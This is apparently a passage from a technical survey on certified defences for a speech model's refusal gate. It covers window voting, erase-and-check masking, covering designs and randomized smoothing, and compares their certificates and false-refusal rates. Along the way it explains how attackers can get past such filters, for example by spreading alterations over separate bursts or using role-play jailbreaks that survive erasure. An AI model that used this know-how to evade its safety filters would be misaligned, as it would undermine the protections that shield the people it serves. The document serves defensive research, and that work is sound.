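Randomized ablation protects against every placement of the altered segments, so it can keep only a small part of the recording. An attacker who covers part of a sentence with one burst of noise has far fewer placements to choose from. A gate can take advantage of this by keeping one unbroken stretch of the recording in each version. A short burst then affects only a few versions, and the base model receives connected speech instead of 80-millisecond fragments.

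### From columns of pixels to windows of time

Soon after their work on randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, applied this idea to pictures in which an attacker may replace everything inside one small square, as with a sticker on a stop sign. Their classifier hides all but a vertical band s pixels wide and gets a label from a base model trained on such bands. It repeats this with the band starting at each column in turn. Bands that run past the right edge continue at the left, so there are as many bands as columns. The classifier then returns the most common label.

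A picture 32 pixels wide needs only 32 passes, so the classifier can count every vote instead of estimating from a sample. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, and a live gate that counts the same votes has no sampling error.

A spectrogram is a kind of picture, with time along its width and frequency along its height, so keeping a band of columns keeps all the frequencies in one window of time. Levine and Feizi also tested square blocks and, on handwritten digits, horizontal rows, but columns gave the best certificates. Rows would not work for sound, because each row is one frequency band over the whole clip, and an attacker who replaces 240 milliseconds of sound can change every row.

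The proof for sound is a matter of counting. Suppose an attacker alters a run of m segments that begins at segment i. A window of s segments contains at least one altered segment if it starts no earlier than i − s + 1 and no later than i + m − 1. That makes m + s − 1 starting points. Every other window gives the base model the same input as before, so its vote stays the same. If n(x) is the number of windows of x that the base model judges refusable, then

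n(x′) ≥ n(x) − (m + s − 1).

With windows of 12 segments, or 0.96 seconds, a run of three altered segments touches 14 of the 60 windows. If the gate refuses when at least half of the windows are refusable, certifying the refusal requires 44 refusable windows on the unaltered clip, or 45 if the gate refuses only when more than half are refusable. A 240-millisecond burst that starts in the middle of a segment touches four segments and 15 windows, so it requires one more refusable window. A run of fifteen segments touches 26 windows and requires 56 refusable windows.

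If the base model is perfect and ties count as refusals, a majority vote allows windows of up to 31 − m segments against a run of m altered segments. For a run of three, the window can be 28 segments, or 2.24 seconds of continuous speech, while randomized ablation could keep only 12 scattered segments. For a run of fifteen, the window can be 16 segments, while randomized ablation could keep only two.

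Wrapping around makes less sense for speech than for pictures, because 11 of the 60 windows join the end of the request to its beginning. A gate could leave those out and use the other 49. A run of three altered segments could still touch 14 of them, so a majority certificate would require 39 refusable windows, or 80% of the windows instead of 73%.

### Results on pictures

Levine and Feizi used bands four pixels wide on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide. They classified 83.8% of the pictures correctly and certified 57.6% against any change to a square of 5 × 5 pixels, which touches 8 of the 32 bands. Randomized ablation, which ignores the shape of the altered area, certified at most 13.3% against changes to 25 pixels.

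That comparison overstates the difference, because Levine and Feizi's best result for randomized ablation came from keeping the fewest pixels they tried. Hammoudeh and Lowd later used validation data to choose how many pixels to keep, and certified 28.2% with the original proof and 36.4% with Jia and colleagues' refinement, both still clearly below the result for bands.

Band width affects both accuracy and the share of images that can be certified. On Levine and Feizi's validation images, bands one pixel wide gave 73% accuracy and certified 51%. Bands eleven pixels wide raised accuracy to 92% but certified only 45%, because the altered square then touches 15 of 32 bands. The best width was about the same for patches of different sizes, so one trained base model could serve for several certificates. Sampling bands at random instead of counting all the votes lowered the best certified share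 from 57.4% to 50.4%. Sampling adds estimation error, and it also requires proof that the correct label keeps a majority, while the full count requires only proof that it keeps the most votes.

Larger photographs were much harder. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% against a 42 × 42 pixel square and classified 44.6% correctly. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three later voting methods with newer networks, which certify 38% to 41% against a smaller 32 × 32 pixel square and reach about 70% accuracy. A method that hides the suspected patch and keeps the rest of the picture did better, with 53.4% certified and 81.4% accuracy.

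### One burst or several

If an attacker alters r segments in q separate runs, the changes touch at most r + q(s − 1) windows. With s = 12, each additional run raises this limit by eleven for the same r, however short the run is. The table compares windows of 12 segments with random selections of 12 segments.

| Altered sound | Windows touched | Random selections touched |
|---|---|---|
| One segment | 12 of 60 (20%) | 20% |
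| One run of 3 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 49.5% |
| One run of 15 | 26 of 60 (43%) | 97.9% |
| Two runs of 3 | 28 of 60 (47%) | 75.5% |
| Two adjacent segments and one isolated | 25 of 60 (42%) | 49.5% |
| Three isolated segments | 36 of 60 (60%) | 49.5% |
| Five isolated segments | all 60 | 68.6% |

Every altered segment appears in a fifth of the versions under both methods. The methods differ in how often several altered segments fall into the same version, where they do no more damage than one. Neighbouring segments share most of their windows. Isolated segments at least 12 apart share none, while a random selection will sometimes include two or three of them. Windows therefore work better than random selection against one or two bursts, and worse against isolated segments.

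At this window length, no majority vote can certify a refusal against three separated runs of altered segments, even if the base model flags every window. A unanimous vote can certify a refusal against a single run of up to 19 segments, or against two runs with up to eight segments between them. Voting has a similar weakness on images. Zhou and colleagues report that the best voting method they tested could not certify any 224-pixel-wide image against two altered squares of 48 × 48 pixels or larger.

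This is a serious drawback for refusals. A sticker has to be in one place, but someone who submits an audio file can change any part of it. An attacker who knows the gate uses one-second windows would spread the alterations out. A window certificate is most useful when something other than the attacker's choice confines the altered sound to one stretch.

A gate can also keep two shorter stretches in each version. Levine and Feizi tested this on handwritten digits. Keeping two square blocks certified 43.4% of the pictures, almost as many as the best single block at 44.0%. Keeping two columns certified only 39.2%, compared with 53.2% for one. In the running example, the gate could divide the clip into ten blocks of six segments and keep each of the 45 possible pairs of blocks. A run of three altered segments would touch at most 17 of the pairs, or 38%, and three isolated ones would touch at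 most 24, or 53%. Both figures lie between those for windows and for random selections. A pair of blocks can also include two words from different parts of a sentence, which a single one-second window cannot do.

### Windows that do not overlap

The gate needs fewer passes if the windows do not overlap. It could cut the clip into five blocks of 12 segments and take one vote per block. Altering a run of up to 13 segments can affect at most two blocks, so if the base model flags all five on the unaltered clip, at least three of those votes remain, which is still a majority.

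Using five separate blocks instead of sixty overlapping windows takes fewer passes, but the base model must then refuse on every block to certify a refusal against a run of three altered segments. With overlapping windows, it can fail to refuse on 16 of the sixty. Blocks allow no failures because even a very short run can cross the border between two blocks and spoil both, which is 40% of the votes. A run of three spoils only 23% of the overlapping windows. For a run of exactly 13 segments, both methods lose the same share of votes.

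Five blocks are an example of the partition voting that Hammoudeh and Lowd use, in which each altered feature can change at most one vote. The groups of features need not be contiguous. Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each group evenly over the whole image, which certified up to 15.6 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than random groups did. They reason that each group should include pixels from across the image because the most informative pixels tend to cluster near the centre and adjacent pixels mostly repeat each other.

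Spreading the groups makes the certificate independent of the altered region's shape. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes to any 24 pixels, anywhere in the picture. With Levine and Feizi's bands, the certified share ranged from 0% to 72.7%, depending on the shape of the 24-pixel rectangle altered. A strip 24 pixels tall and one wide touches only four of the 32 bands, which are each four pixels wide, but the same strip laid on its side touches 27.

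For speech, contiguous blocks give a guarantee at least as strong as the same number of interleaved groups. With seven groups, three scattered segments can change three votes under either arrangement. Seven consecutive segments can change all seven votes if each group takes every seventh segment, but only two if the groups are contiguous blocks of eight or nine. Interleaving could still produce better votes, since it spreads an incriminating word over several groups. But neighbouring segments of speech do not repeat each other as neighbouring pixels do, and listeners recognise a word by the order of its sounds. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that a model cannot use the relation between features in different groups. No one appears to have compared the two arrangements on spoken requests.

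### Certificates for malware files

Program files are the closest precedent for recordings, since they are also long one-dimensional sequences. Attackers often add or replace a block of bytes to get malware past a detector, because changes scattered at random would break the program. They also have a one-sided goal, which is to get a harmful file accepted.

In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) cut files into non-overlapping windows and classified each with MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. They then took a majority vote, counting ties as malware. The number of windows made a large difference. An undefended MalConv classified 98.6% of test files correctly.

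| Windows per file | Correct without attack | Certified when two windows may change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% |

The last column makes small windows look better than they are, because two small windows hold fewer bytes than two large ones. For an altered stretch of about 250 kilobytes, the certified share was 40.9% with eight windows and 45.1% with 24. The figure for four windows is also low because the score covers harmless files as well as malicious ones, and the rule cannot certify a harmless file with only four votes and ties counted as malware.

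Accuracy without attack fell as the windows shrank. Saha and colleagues explain that a smaller window is less likely to contain enough malicious features for a stable prediction. The same problem arises when a gate checks a request one second at a time.

A later malware detector worked well with much smaller pieces, however. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, cut files of up to one megabyte into 512-byte chunks, so the largest files get about 2,000 votes. With MalConv as the base model, accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% without the defense. They certified 93.5% of files against an altered stretch as long as 10% of the file, 88.2% at 20% and 40.3% at 45%. No certificate is possible at 50%, because the attacker controls half the votes.

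Several differences may explain the contrast with Saha and colleagues, who certified 47% with 20 windows when about a tenth of the input could change. The two groups used different files, and Saha and colleagues fed MalConv a fixed length of two megabytes. Shorter files are normally padded with zeros to reach that length, and windows full of zeros contain no evidence. In Gibert and colleagues' main tests with MalConv, chunk size hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that many short pieces of these malicious files could be recognised on their own. In the running example, 10% and 20% of the clip correspond to runs of 6 and 12 segments. We could expect similar certificates for a speech gate only if most short pieces of a harmful request were equally recognisable.

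Gibert and colleagues also handle inserted content. New bytes in the middle of a file would normally shift and change all later chunks. They prevent this by padding each section to a whole number of chunks, so content inserted between sections adds new chunks without changing the old ones. Each new chunk adds one vote for "harmless" without removing a vote for "malicious", so insertions are easier to certify than replacements. They certified 93.7% of files when the inserted content was 20% as long as the file, and 85.6% when it was half as long.

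A recording has no section headers to align, but overlapping windows can partly replace them. Suppose the gate uses the 49 windows that do not wrap around, gives the base model no information about a window's position, and refuses when at least a fixed number of windows are refusable. An attacker who inserts any whole number of segments at one point would break at most the 11 windows that spanned that point, and all the others would still occur in the longer clip. As with random deletion, the proof would still fail if the attacker inserted a 50-millisecond sound. Longer harmless recordings would also have more chances to reach the fixed number by mistake, because they have more windows.

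Gibert and colleagues compared their detector with the random-deletion method of Huang and colleagues. An attack that added 10,000 optimised bytes to unused space in the malware and at its end reduced the random-deletion detector's accuracy from 97.8% to 73.8%, while their own detector's fell from 96.8% to 95.8%. However, they set the random-deletion method to delete only 3% of bytes, so almost all of the added bytes reached the base model in every version. The result reflects that low deletion rate more than a weakness of random deletion in general.

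### When one second of a harmful request sounds harmless

The request "tell me how to get into my neighbour's flat while she's away" has twelve words and would take about 4.8 seconds to say. A window of 0.96 seconds holds two or three of them, such as "tell me how" or "flat while she's". Hardly any window would justify a refusal on its own, because the harm comes from the words in combination. A majority certificate against a run of three altered segments would need 44 such windows to justify a refusal.

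A simple model shows how long the harmful part of a request has to be. Suppose it lasts w segments, and the base model flags a window if it contains at least g of them. Then w + s − 1 − 2(g − 1) windows are refusable. If the gate refuses at t refusable windows, a certificate against a run of m segments requires

w ≥ t + m + 2(g − 1).

Suppose the base model needs five harmful segments, about one word, to refuse, and the attacker can alter a run of three. A majority vote with t = 30 then requires a harmful part of 41 segments (3.3 seconds, or about eight of the twelve words). Lowering the threshold to six windows, or 10%, reduces this to 17 segments, between three and four words. If one refused window is enough to refuse the whole request, the harmful part needs only 12 segments, but one mistaken refusal among the 60 windows then blocks a harmless request.

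The condition does not depend on the window length s, because lengthening the window by one segment adds one version that the base model can flag and one that the attacker can affect. Longer windows help only if the extra context improves the base model's judgement, as it probably would for the request about the flat.

Training cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Both malware detectors learned from pieces given the whole file's label, whether or not the piece itself contained anything malicious. A speech gate trained this way would learn to flag "tell me how" whenever it came from a harmful request, although many harmless requests begin with the same words. If recordings of a harmful and a harmless request are identical except for one five-segment word, 44 of their 60 windows are the same. The base model has to give the same answers on those windows. Certifying the harmful request against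 a run of three altered segments while letting the harmless one through requires a difference of at least 15 votes, which must come from the 16 windows that contain part of the word. The base model would have to recognise the word in at least 15 of them, including one that holds only 80 milliseconds of it.

Levine and Feizi's base model can also abstain when a band contains too little evidence, which could help here. On handwritten digits, where many bands are completely black, abstaining raised the best certified share from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where every band shows something. In a speech gate, a window containing only "tell me how" could count as an abstention instead of a vote for "harmless". The gate would then compare refusable windows with harmless ones. An attacker could flip each of the 14 touched windows from refusable to harmless, reducing the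 lead by two each time, so a lead of 28 would be enough. A clip with 34 refusable windows, 6 harmless ones and 20 abstentions would be certified, even though it has far fewer than the 44 refusable windows needed without abstentions. The base model would also have to recognise harmless speech as harmless, because a request that produced only abstentions would end in a tie, which the gate refuses.

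For requests like the one about the flat, longer windows with a lower threshold are more promising. A window of 30 segments holds 2.4 seconds of audio, or about six words. Three altered segments in a row overlap 32 of the 60 windows, so a gate that refuses when six windows are flagged can certify the refusal if the base model flags 38 of the 60, or 63%. Randomized ablation with the same amount of sound and the same threshold requires the base model to flag 98.1% of the ablated copies, which contain fragments instead of connected speech. The gate would still refuse any harmless request in which six windows sounded harmful, and its certificate would not cover changes to three isolated segments, which can overlap every window.

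## Erasing each suspected stretch and checking the rest

A voting gate keeps only a small part of the recording in each version, so that enough versions still produce a vote to refuse after the attack has spoiled some of them. A gate that refuses on a single alarm needs just one version without the attacker's sound, so it can hide one short stretch at a time and judge the rest. Each version then keeps most of the request, but one false alarm is enough to refuse a harmless request.

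### Erase-and-check for text prompts

Kumar and colleagues based their certificates for text on this idea, using a procedure they call erase-and-check. In the simplest case, the attacker adds a suffix to a harmful prompt. The procedure gives a safety filter the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a maximum erase length. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure refuses the prompt.

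Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and α a suffix no longer than the maximum erase length. When the procedure receives P + α, one of the versions it checks has exactly α erased. That version is P, so the filter flags it and the procedure refuses, whatever α contains.

The same argument works for a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, if the procedure erases every possible block, and for tokens scattered through the prompt, if it erases every possible subset. Kumar and colleagues call these insertion and infusion. The certified rate is the same in all three cases because it depends only on whether the filter flags P. But the number of checks differs enormously, as the table shows for a maximum of six erased tokens and prompts of 14 tokens (about the average length of their safe prompts) and 30 tokens (the longest).

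| Added tokens | Checks, 14-token prompt | Checks, 30-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 7 | 7 |
| One inserted block | 70 | 166 |
| Scattered tokens | 6,476 | 768,212 |

The certified rates are 92% with Llama 2, measured on 520 harmful prompts, and 100% with DistilBERT, measured on 120. The Llama 2 filter's answers vary from run to run, so its rate is an average over the collection and not a proof about each prompt. In suffix mode with up to 20 tokens erased, 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. In insertion mode with blocks of up to 30 tokens erased, DistilBERT still passed 98.3%, and checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds. Erasing scattered tokens took much longer, with the average time rising from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. At six tokens, 99.2% of safe prompts passed.

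Kumar and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the suffix lengths that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify against. Adding a suffix of 10 tokens creates 10 new versions that contain some of the attacker's text, and in the worst case the filter passes them all. The vote therefore cannot certify against a suffix longer than half the maximum erase length, or one at least as long as the number of versions of the clean prompt that the filter flags. That number is often small because a harmful prompt that has lost its last few words may no longer look harmful. On 50 harmful prompts, even this upper limit for voting was well below erase-and-check's certified rate at most suffix lengths.

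Erasing does not help when the attack is spread across the whole text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that fluent role-play jailbreaks succeeded equally often whether the procedure erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

### What erasing removes from a recording

If an attacker adds sound before, after or between parts of a spoken request, cutting out the added sound restores the original recording, and the proof for text carries over unless the added sound starts partway through a segment. If the attacker overlays or replaces sound, erasing the altered stretch also removes any original speech at that point, so the gate can recover at best the original request with a gap in it.

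It is then no longer enough for the filter to flag the intact recording. Call a set of segments that the gate hides together a mask, and suppose the gate refuses if the filter flags the recording under any mask on a fixed list. The refusal of a harmful recording x is certified if, for every set of segments that the attacker may alter, the list contains a mask that

- hides all the altered segments, and
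- leaves a remainder of x that the filter flags.

Under such a mask, the altered recording x′ is identical to the original x, because they differ only in segments the mask hides. The filter's output is therefore the same for both, so the gate refuses x′. As with the voting methods, this requires that hidden segments don't affect the filter's output.

The developer has to check the masked versions of each harmful test recording, whereas for text one accuracy figure on intact prompts was enough. The filter also needs different training. Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short and incomplete. They trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts, labelled safe, but left out shortened harmful prompts because these need not be harmful. Both choices reduce false refusals without weakening the text certificate, which only needs the filter to flag the complete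 prompt. For overlaid sound, the certificate needs the filter to flag masked harmful recordings, and a filter trained to pass incomplete requests would miss some of them.

### Masks that cover every location

A gate could hide each of the 58 possible runs of three segments in turn, but slightly longer masks need fewer checks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, worked out how to space them for pictures in which an attacker may replace one patch. Along one dimension, masks that start a fixed number of positions apart cover every patch if

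mask length = patch length + spacing − 1.

If runs are three segments long and masks start three segments apart, each mask must be five segments long. The mask over segments 7 to 11, for example, hides any run that starts at segment 7, 8 or 9. Nineteen masks start at segments 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 55, and one more starts at segment 56 to reach the end of the clip. These 20 masks cover all 58 runs, and fewer would not be enough because each covers only three starting positions. To cover any burst of 240 milliseconds, including one that starts in the middle of a segment, the gate can instead use 19 masks of six segments.

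Each of the 20 versions keeps 55 segments, or 4.4 seconds of sound. The earlier request, "tell me how to get into my neighbour's flat while she's away", loses about one word per version. Most versions would still sound like a request for help with a break-in, whereas hardly any one-second window did. The hardest version to flag is probably the one without "neighbour's", which could come from someone locked out of a shared flat. Each mask covers some run of segments that no other mask covers, so the filter has to flag all 20 versions. If it misses one, an attack on the run that only that mask covers might succeed.

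Longer masks reduce the number of checks but can hide a whole word. The table shows how much of a five-segment word remains under the worst mask, and how many harmless requests the gate would refuse if each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

| Mask length | Masks needed | Word left at worst | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 segments | 58 | 160 ms | 5.6% |
| 4 segments | 29 | 80 ms | 2.9% |
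| 5 segments | 20 | nothing | 2.0% |
| 8 segments | 10 | nothing | 1.0% |

The third column matters when a single word makes the request harmful. If a five-segment mask hides exactly that word, it leaves the same audio as the same mask leaves of a harmless request with a different word in that place. Certifying the first request then forces the gate to refuse the second, however good the filter is. With three-segment masks, at least two segments of the word remain, so a sufficiently good filter could in principle distinguish the two requests.

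### Why PatchCleanser masks twice

When an image classifier labels masked copies of a picture, the one label that differs from the rest isn't necessarily correct. If the classifier labels 35 copies "cat" and one "dog", the picture may show a dog, and only that one mask may have hidden the attacker's patch. But the picture may also show a cat, with a patch designed to make the classifier label one masked copy "dog".

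When the masked versions disagree, PatchCleanser runs a second round of masking. It takes each version whose label differs from the majority and applies every mask again, one at a time, on top of the first. If all the resulting versions keep the minority label, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct label whenever the classifier is right on every version of the clean picture with one or two masks. Some first mask hides the whole patch, so the classifier labels that version correctly, and it still does under every second mask. A wrong minority answer can only come from a first mask that leaves some of the patch visible. One of the second masks then hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the answers under the second masks don't all agree and the procedure rejects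 the wrong one.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Without an attack, it classified 83.9% correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network undefended. Levine and Feizi's method, which votes over vertical bands, certified 14.0% and classified 44.4% correctly on the same test. The difference comes largely from how much of the picture the classifier can use. Voting on small pieces requires a network that can recognise an object from a narrow band, while PatchCleanser works with any classifier that tolerates gaps.

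A refusal gate does not need the second round for its proof, because it has only one answer to protect. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence for pictures, is closer to this situation. It raises an alert when the masked versions disagree. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can force it to raise alerts all the time, but for the gate an alert is a refusal, which an attacker with a harmful request wants to avoid. Guaranteeing either the right label or an alert is also easier than guaranteeing the right label alone. With the same masks and patch size, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet pictures, though at that setting it raised more alerts on clean ones.

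Counting labels can also avoid the second round. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) arrange the masks so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly k times, their classifier returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser's. But under the rule as they describe it, an attacker who controls the versions whose masks don't cover the patch could let one of them keep the correct label. That label would then appear k + 1 times, and the classifier would return the majority label, which the attacker chose. A gate that refuses on one alarm does not have this problem, because additional alarms never cancel a refusal.

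The closest parallel in vision is a defence for object detectors, where the attacker wants the system to miss something. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) considers a patch that makes a car fail to detect a pedestrian. Its detector reports objects found in any masked version of the picture, after merging duplicates. To certify an object, it checks that for every possible patch location, some mask removes the whole patch and leaves the object detectable. This is the same test as for the gate. *ObjectSeeker* certified between 10 and 40 percentage points more objects than the previous method, and performance on clean pictures fell by only about 1%.

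When masks overlap heavily, checking locations one at a time requires less of the filter than counting alarms does. If the gate uses all 56 positions of a five-segment mask, up to three masks hide any given run, and the filter has to flag only one of the resulting versions. If one version loses a crucial word, a mask shifted by one segment may leave enough of it for the filter to flag. The extra masks add 36 checks and the false alarms that come with them.

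ObjectSeeker's masks hide one side of the picture at a time, so they do not depend on the patch's size. A speech gate could similarly make nine cuts, one after every sixth segment, and judge the parts before and after each cut separately. At least one of these 18 parts would be untouched by almost any single altered run, whatever its length. But a burst in the middle of the clip would leave less than two seconds of untouched speech on either side. For the request about the flat, the first part would be "tell me how to" and the second "flat while she's away".

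### Several bursts, or isolated segments

To cover two separate runs of up to three segments each, the gate can apply two of its 20 masks at once. There are 190 pairs of masks, and each pair hides up to ten segments, or 800 milliseconds. Covering three runs requires 1,140 triples, each hiding up to 15 segments, a quarter of the clip. PatchCleanser's test for two patches takes more computation because it requires the correct answer under every combination of four masks. With 20 masks, 4,845 of these combinations use four different masks.

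Separate patches are also harder to certify against than a single patch of the same total area. Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% of 500 ImageNet pictures against one patch covering 2% of the pixels, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

For three isolated segments out of 60, hiding exactly three at a time takes 34,220 checks, one for each possible choice. Hiding more segments at a time takes far fewer checks, and every choice of three must still lie inside some mask. Mathematicians call such a list of masks a covering design. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) defines this as a family of equal-sized subsets that together contain every possible choice of a given number of points. Here the points are the segments and the subsets are the masks.

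A simple design cuts the clip into equal blocks and hides every possible set of three blocks. Any three segments lie in at most three blocks, so one of the masks hides them all. Other designs may need fewer masks, but a mask of K segments contains only C(K, 3) of the C(60, 3) possible triples, so at least C(60, 3)/C(K, 3) masks are necessary. Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues give the general form of this bound in *Asymptotically optimal covering designs* and show that the best designs come close to it when the number of segments is very large.

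| Segments hidden | Sound kept | Checks with blocks | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.56 s | 34,220 | 34,220 |
| 9 | 4.08 s | 1,140 | 408 |
| 15 | 3.6 s | 220 | 76 |
| 30 | 2.4 s | 20 | 9 |
| 45 | 1.2 s | 4 | 3 |

An online database, *Covering Designs*, lists the best known designs for up to 99 points and masks of up to 25, so for masks of 9 or 15 segments a developer could look up a value between those in the last two columns. In the bottom row, four checks are the minimum, because with only three versions an attacker could alter one remaining segment in each and leave none clean.

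The bottom row is the same as the earlier gate with four groups of 15 segments, which refuses when the base model flags any group, so erasing and partitioning are two ends of one range. As a gate hides more of the recording, it needs fewer checks, but it runs them on fragments instead of nearly complete requests. The row with 20 checks may be a reasonable compromise, since each version keeps half the recording in three blocks of 800 milliseconds, each long enough for about two words. No one has measured how often a speech filter would flag harmful requests cut up like this.

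### One false alarm refuses the request

If each check flags a harmless request with probability ε, and the errors are independent, a gate with N checks refuses a share 1 − (1 − ε)^N of harmless requests.

| Alterations covered | Checks | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 3 segments | 20 | 2% | 18% |
| Two runs of 3 | 190 | 17% | 85% |
| Three runs of 3 | 1,140 | 68% | nearly 100% |
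| Three isolated segments, hiding only those | 34,220 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

An error rate of 0.1% per check is optimistic for speech. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that open speech models with no added defence refused 17.1% of harmless requests, and 30.7% when a guard screened the audio first.

Assuming that errors are independent is probably too pessimistic, though. Any two of the 20 versions share at least 50 of the clip's 60 segments, so a filter that correctly passes one will usually pass the other. If the errors always fell on the same requests, a gate with 1,140 checks would refuse no more harmless requests than a gate with one. Kumar and colleagues' results for scattered tokens show how far errors can be from independent. A safe prompt of average length went through 6,476 checks. If each check had independently raised a false alarm 0.1% of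 the time, more than 99% of such prompts would have triggered at least one, but the procedure refused only one of the 120 test prompts. The sample is small, and a true refusal rate of up to about 4.5% would be consistent with it.

DistilBERT's accuracy on safe prompts fell more slowly than Llama 2's as the number of checks grew, probably partly because of its training. DistilBERT had been trained on shortened versions of safe prompts, labelled safe, for each type of attack, and Llama 2 had not. Kumar and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's advantage to this training. Their safe prompts were also easy to tell from the harmful ones. ChatGPT had written them on subjects such as Marie Curie and solar energy, and removing a few words from a question about Marie Curie is unlikely to make it look harmful.

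Other harmless requests are much more sensitive to a missing word. If a mask hides "stop" in "how do I stop someone getting into my flat" or "weeds" in "how do I kill the weeds behind the house", the remainder can sound like a request the gate should refuse. These wrongful refusals recur every time someone asks the question, and a better filter cannot remove all of them, because a harmful request with a gap in the same place might sound identical.

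For a speech gate, the training data would have to include masked recordings of both harmful and harmless requests, so that the filter learns to flag the harmful ones and pass the others despite the gaps. Results on pictures suggest choosing the masks on which the classifier performs worst. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained PatchCleanser's classifier on such masks rather than random ones, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% against a patch covering 3% of the picture. Trying every pair of masks would have taken 666 passes per training picture. They found the worst single mask and then the worst second mask to add to it, which took 71. A gate that hides one mask at a time would need only the first search, which would take 20 passes per recording. Training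 cannot help where a mask hides all the evidence. Saha, Yu and colleagues found pictures in which two masks covered the whole object, and no classifier can certify those with the same masks.

### Between one alarm and a vote

Refusing on a single alarm is the strictest version of the threshold rule. With 20 masks, the threshold τ is 1/20. A run of three altered segments can affect as many as 19 of the 20 versions, so Δ is 19/20. The condition p − Δ ≥ τ then requires p = 1, so again the filter must flag every version of the unaltered clip. A covering list always includes an unaffected version, while a random sample might not.

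A gate can be slightly less strict if the masks cover each location twice. Forty masks of five segments, a few of them cut short at the ends of the clip, can hide every run of three segments in exactly two versions. If the filter flags all 40 versions of the unaltered clip, it will still flag at least two after an attack alters any run of three, so the gate can refuse only when at least two versions are flagged. If each version had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged by mistake, false refusals would fall from 2% to 0.08%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the two masks that hide a given word overlap heavily and are likely to cause the same mistake.

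The gate could also confirm an alarm with a second round of masking, like PatchCleanser's. When the filter flags a version, the gate adds each of the other 19 masks in turn and refuses only if the filter flags every resulting version. The certificate then requires an alarm for each of the 20 single masks and 190 pairs on the unaltered clip, so the filter must recognise the request with as many as ten segments missing. A harmless request that raises no alarm still takes only 20 passes. The second round would filter out isolated errors, such as an alarm that depends on exactly where one mask ends. It would help less with "how do I kill the … behind the house", which still sounds alarming under most second masks, although a mask over "kill" would remove the alarm and let the request through. The same mask would also remove the alarm for many harmful requests that depend on that word, so the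 gate could no longer certify their refusal.

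## Adding noise to the waveform

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced for images, protects against quiet changes anywhere in the recording, whereas hiding segments protects against changes of any loudness but only in a few places. The gate still takes a vote, but each version is now the whole recording with random noise added.

### A limit on energy

The gate adds a fresh random number to each of the 76,800 numbers in the waveform. The noise is Gaussian, so small values are common and large ones rare, and the developer chooses its standard deviation, σ. Let p be the share of noisy copies that the base model flags. Cohen and colleagues proved that a majority for refusal survives every change δ whose length is below

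R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The length of δ, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 3.1 at 0.999, so a bare majority certifies almost nothing, and a vote of 99.9% certifies about three times as much as a vote of 84%.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy recordings, one around the original and one around the altered version. If the alteration is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, and the base model gives the same answer to the same sound whichever cloud it came from. The worst case is a base model that flags exactly those sounds that become rarest when the cloud moves. For Gaussian noise, these sounds all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which reduces the problem to one dimension:

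p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives R. For a gate with a different threshold τ, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a safety filter. Lowering τ from one half to 0.01 adds 2.3σ to the radius.

These formulas depend on the change only through its length, the square of which is its total energy. A faint hiss through all 60 segments and a sharp click in one of them are treated the same if their energies are equal. The gate therefore doesn't require information about which segments the attacker altered, or how many. But the limit is no higher when the attacker altered only three, and a loud enough sound exceeds it however short it is.

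Audio researchers usually state the size of a change as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 20 log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), where x is the speech and δ is the change. At 20 dB the change has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, and at 40 dB it has a hundredth. A certificate that holds at a lower ratio is stronger because it covers louder changes.

### Keywords, voices and transcripts

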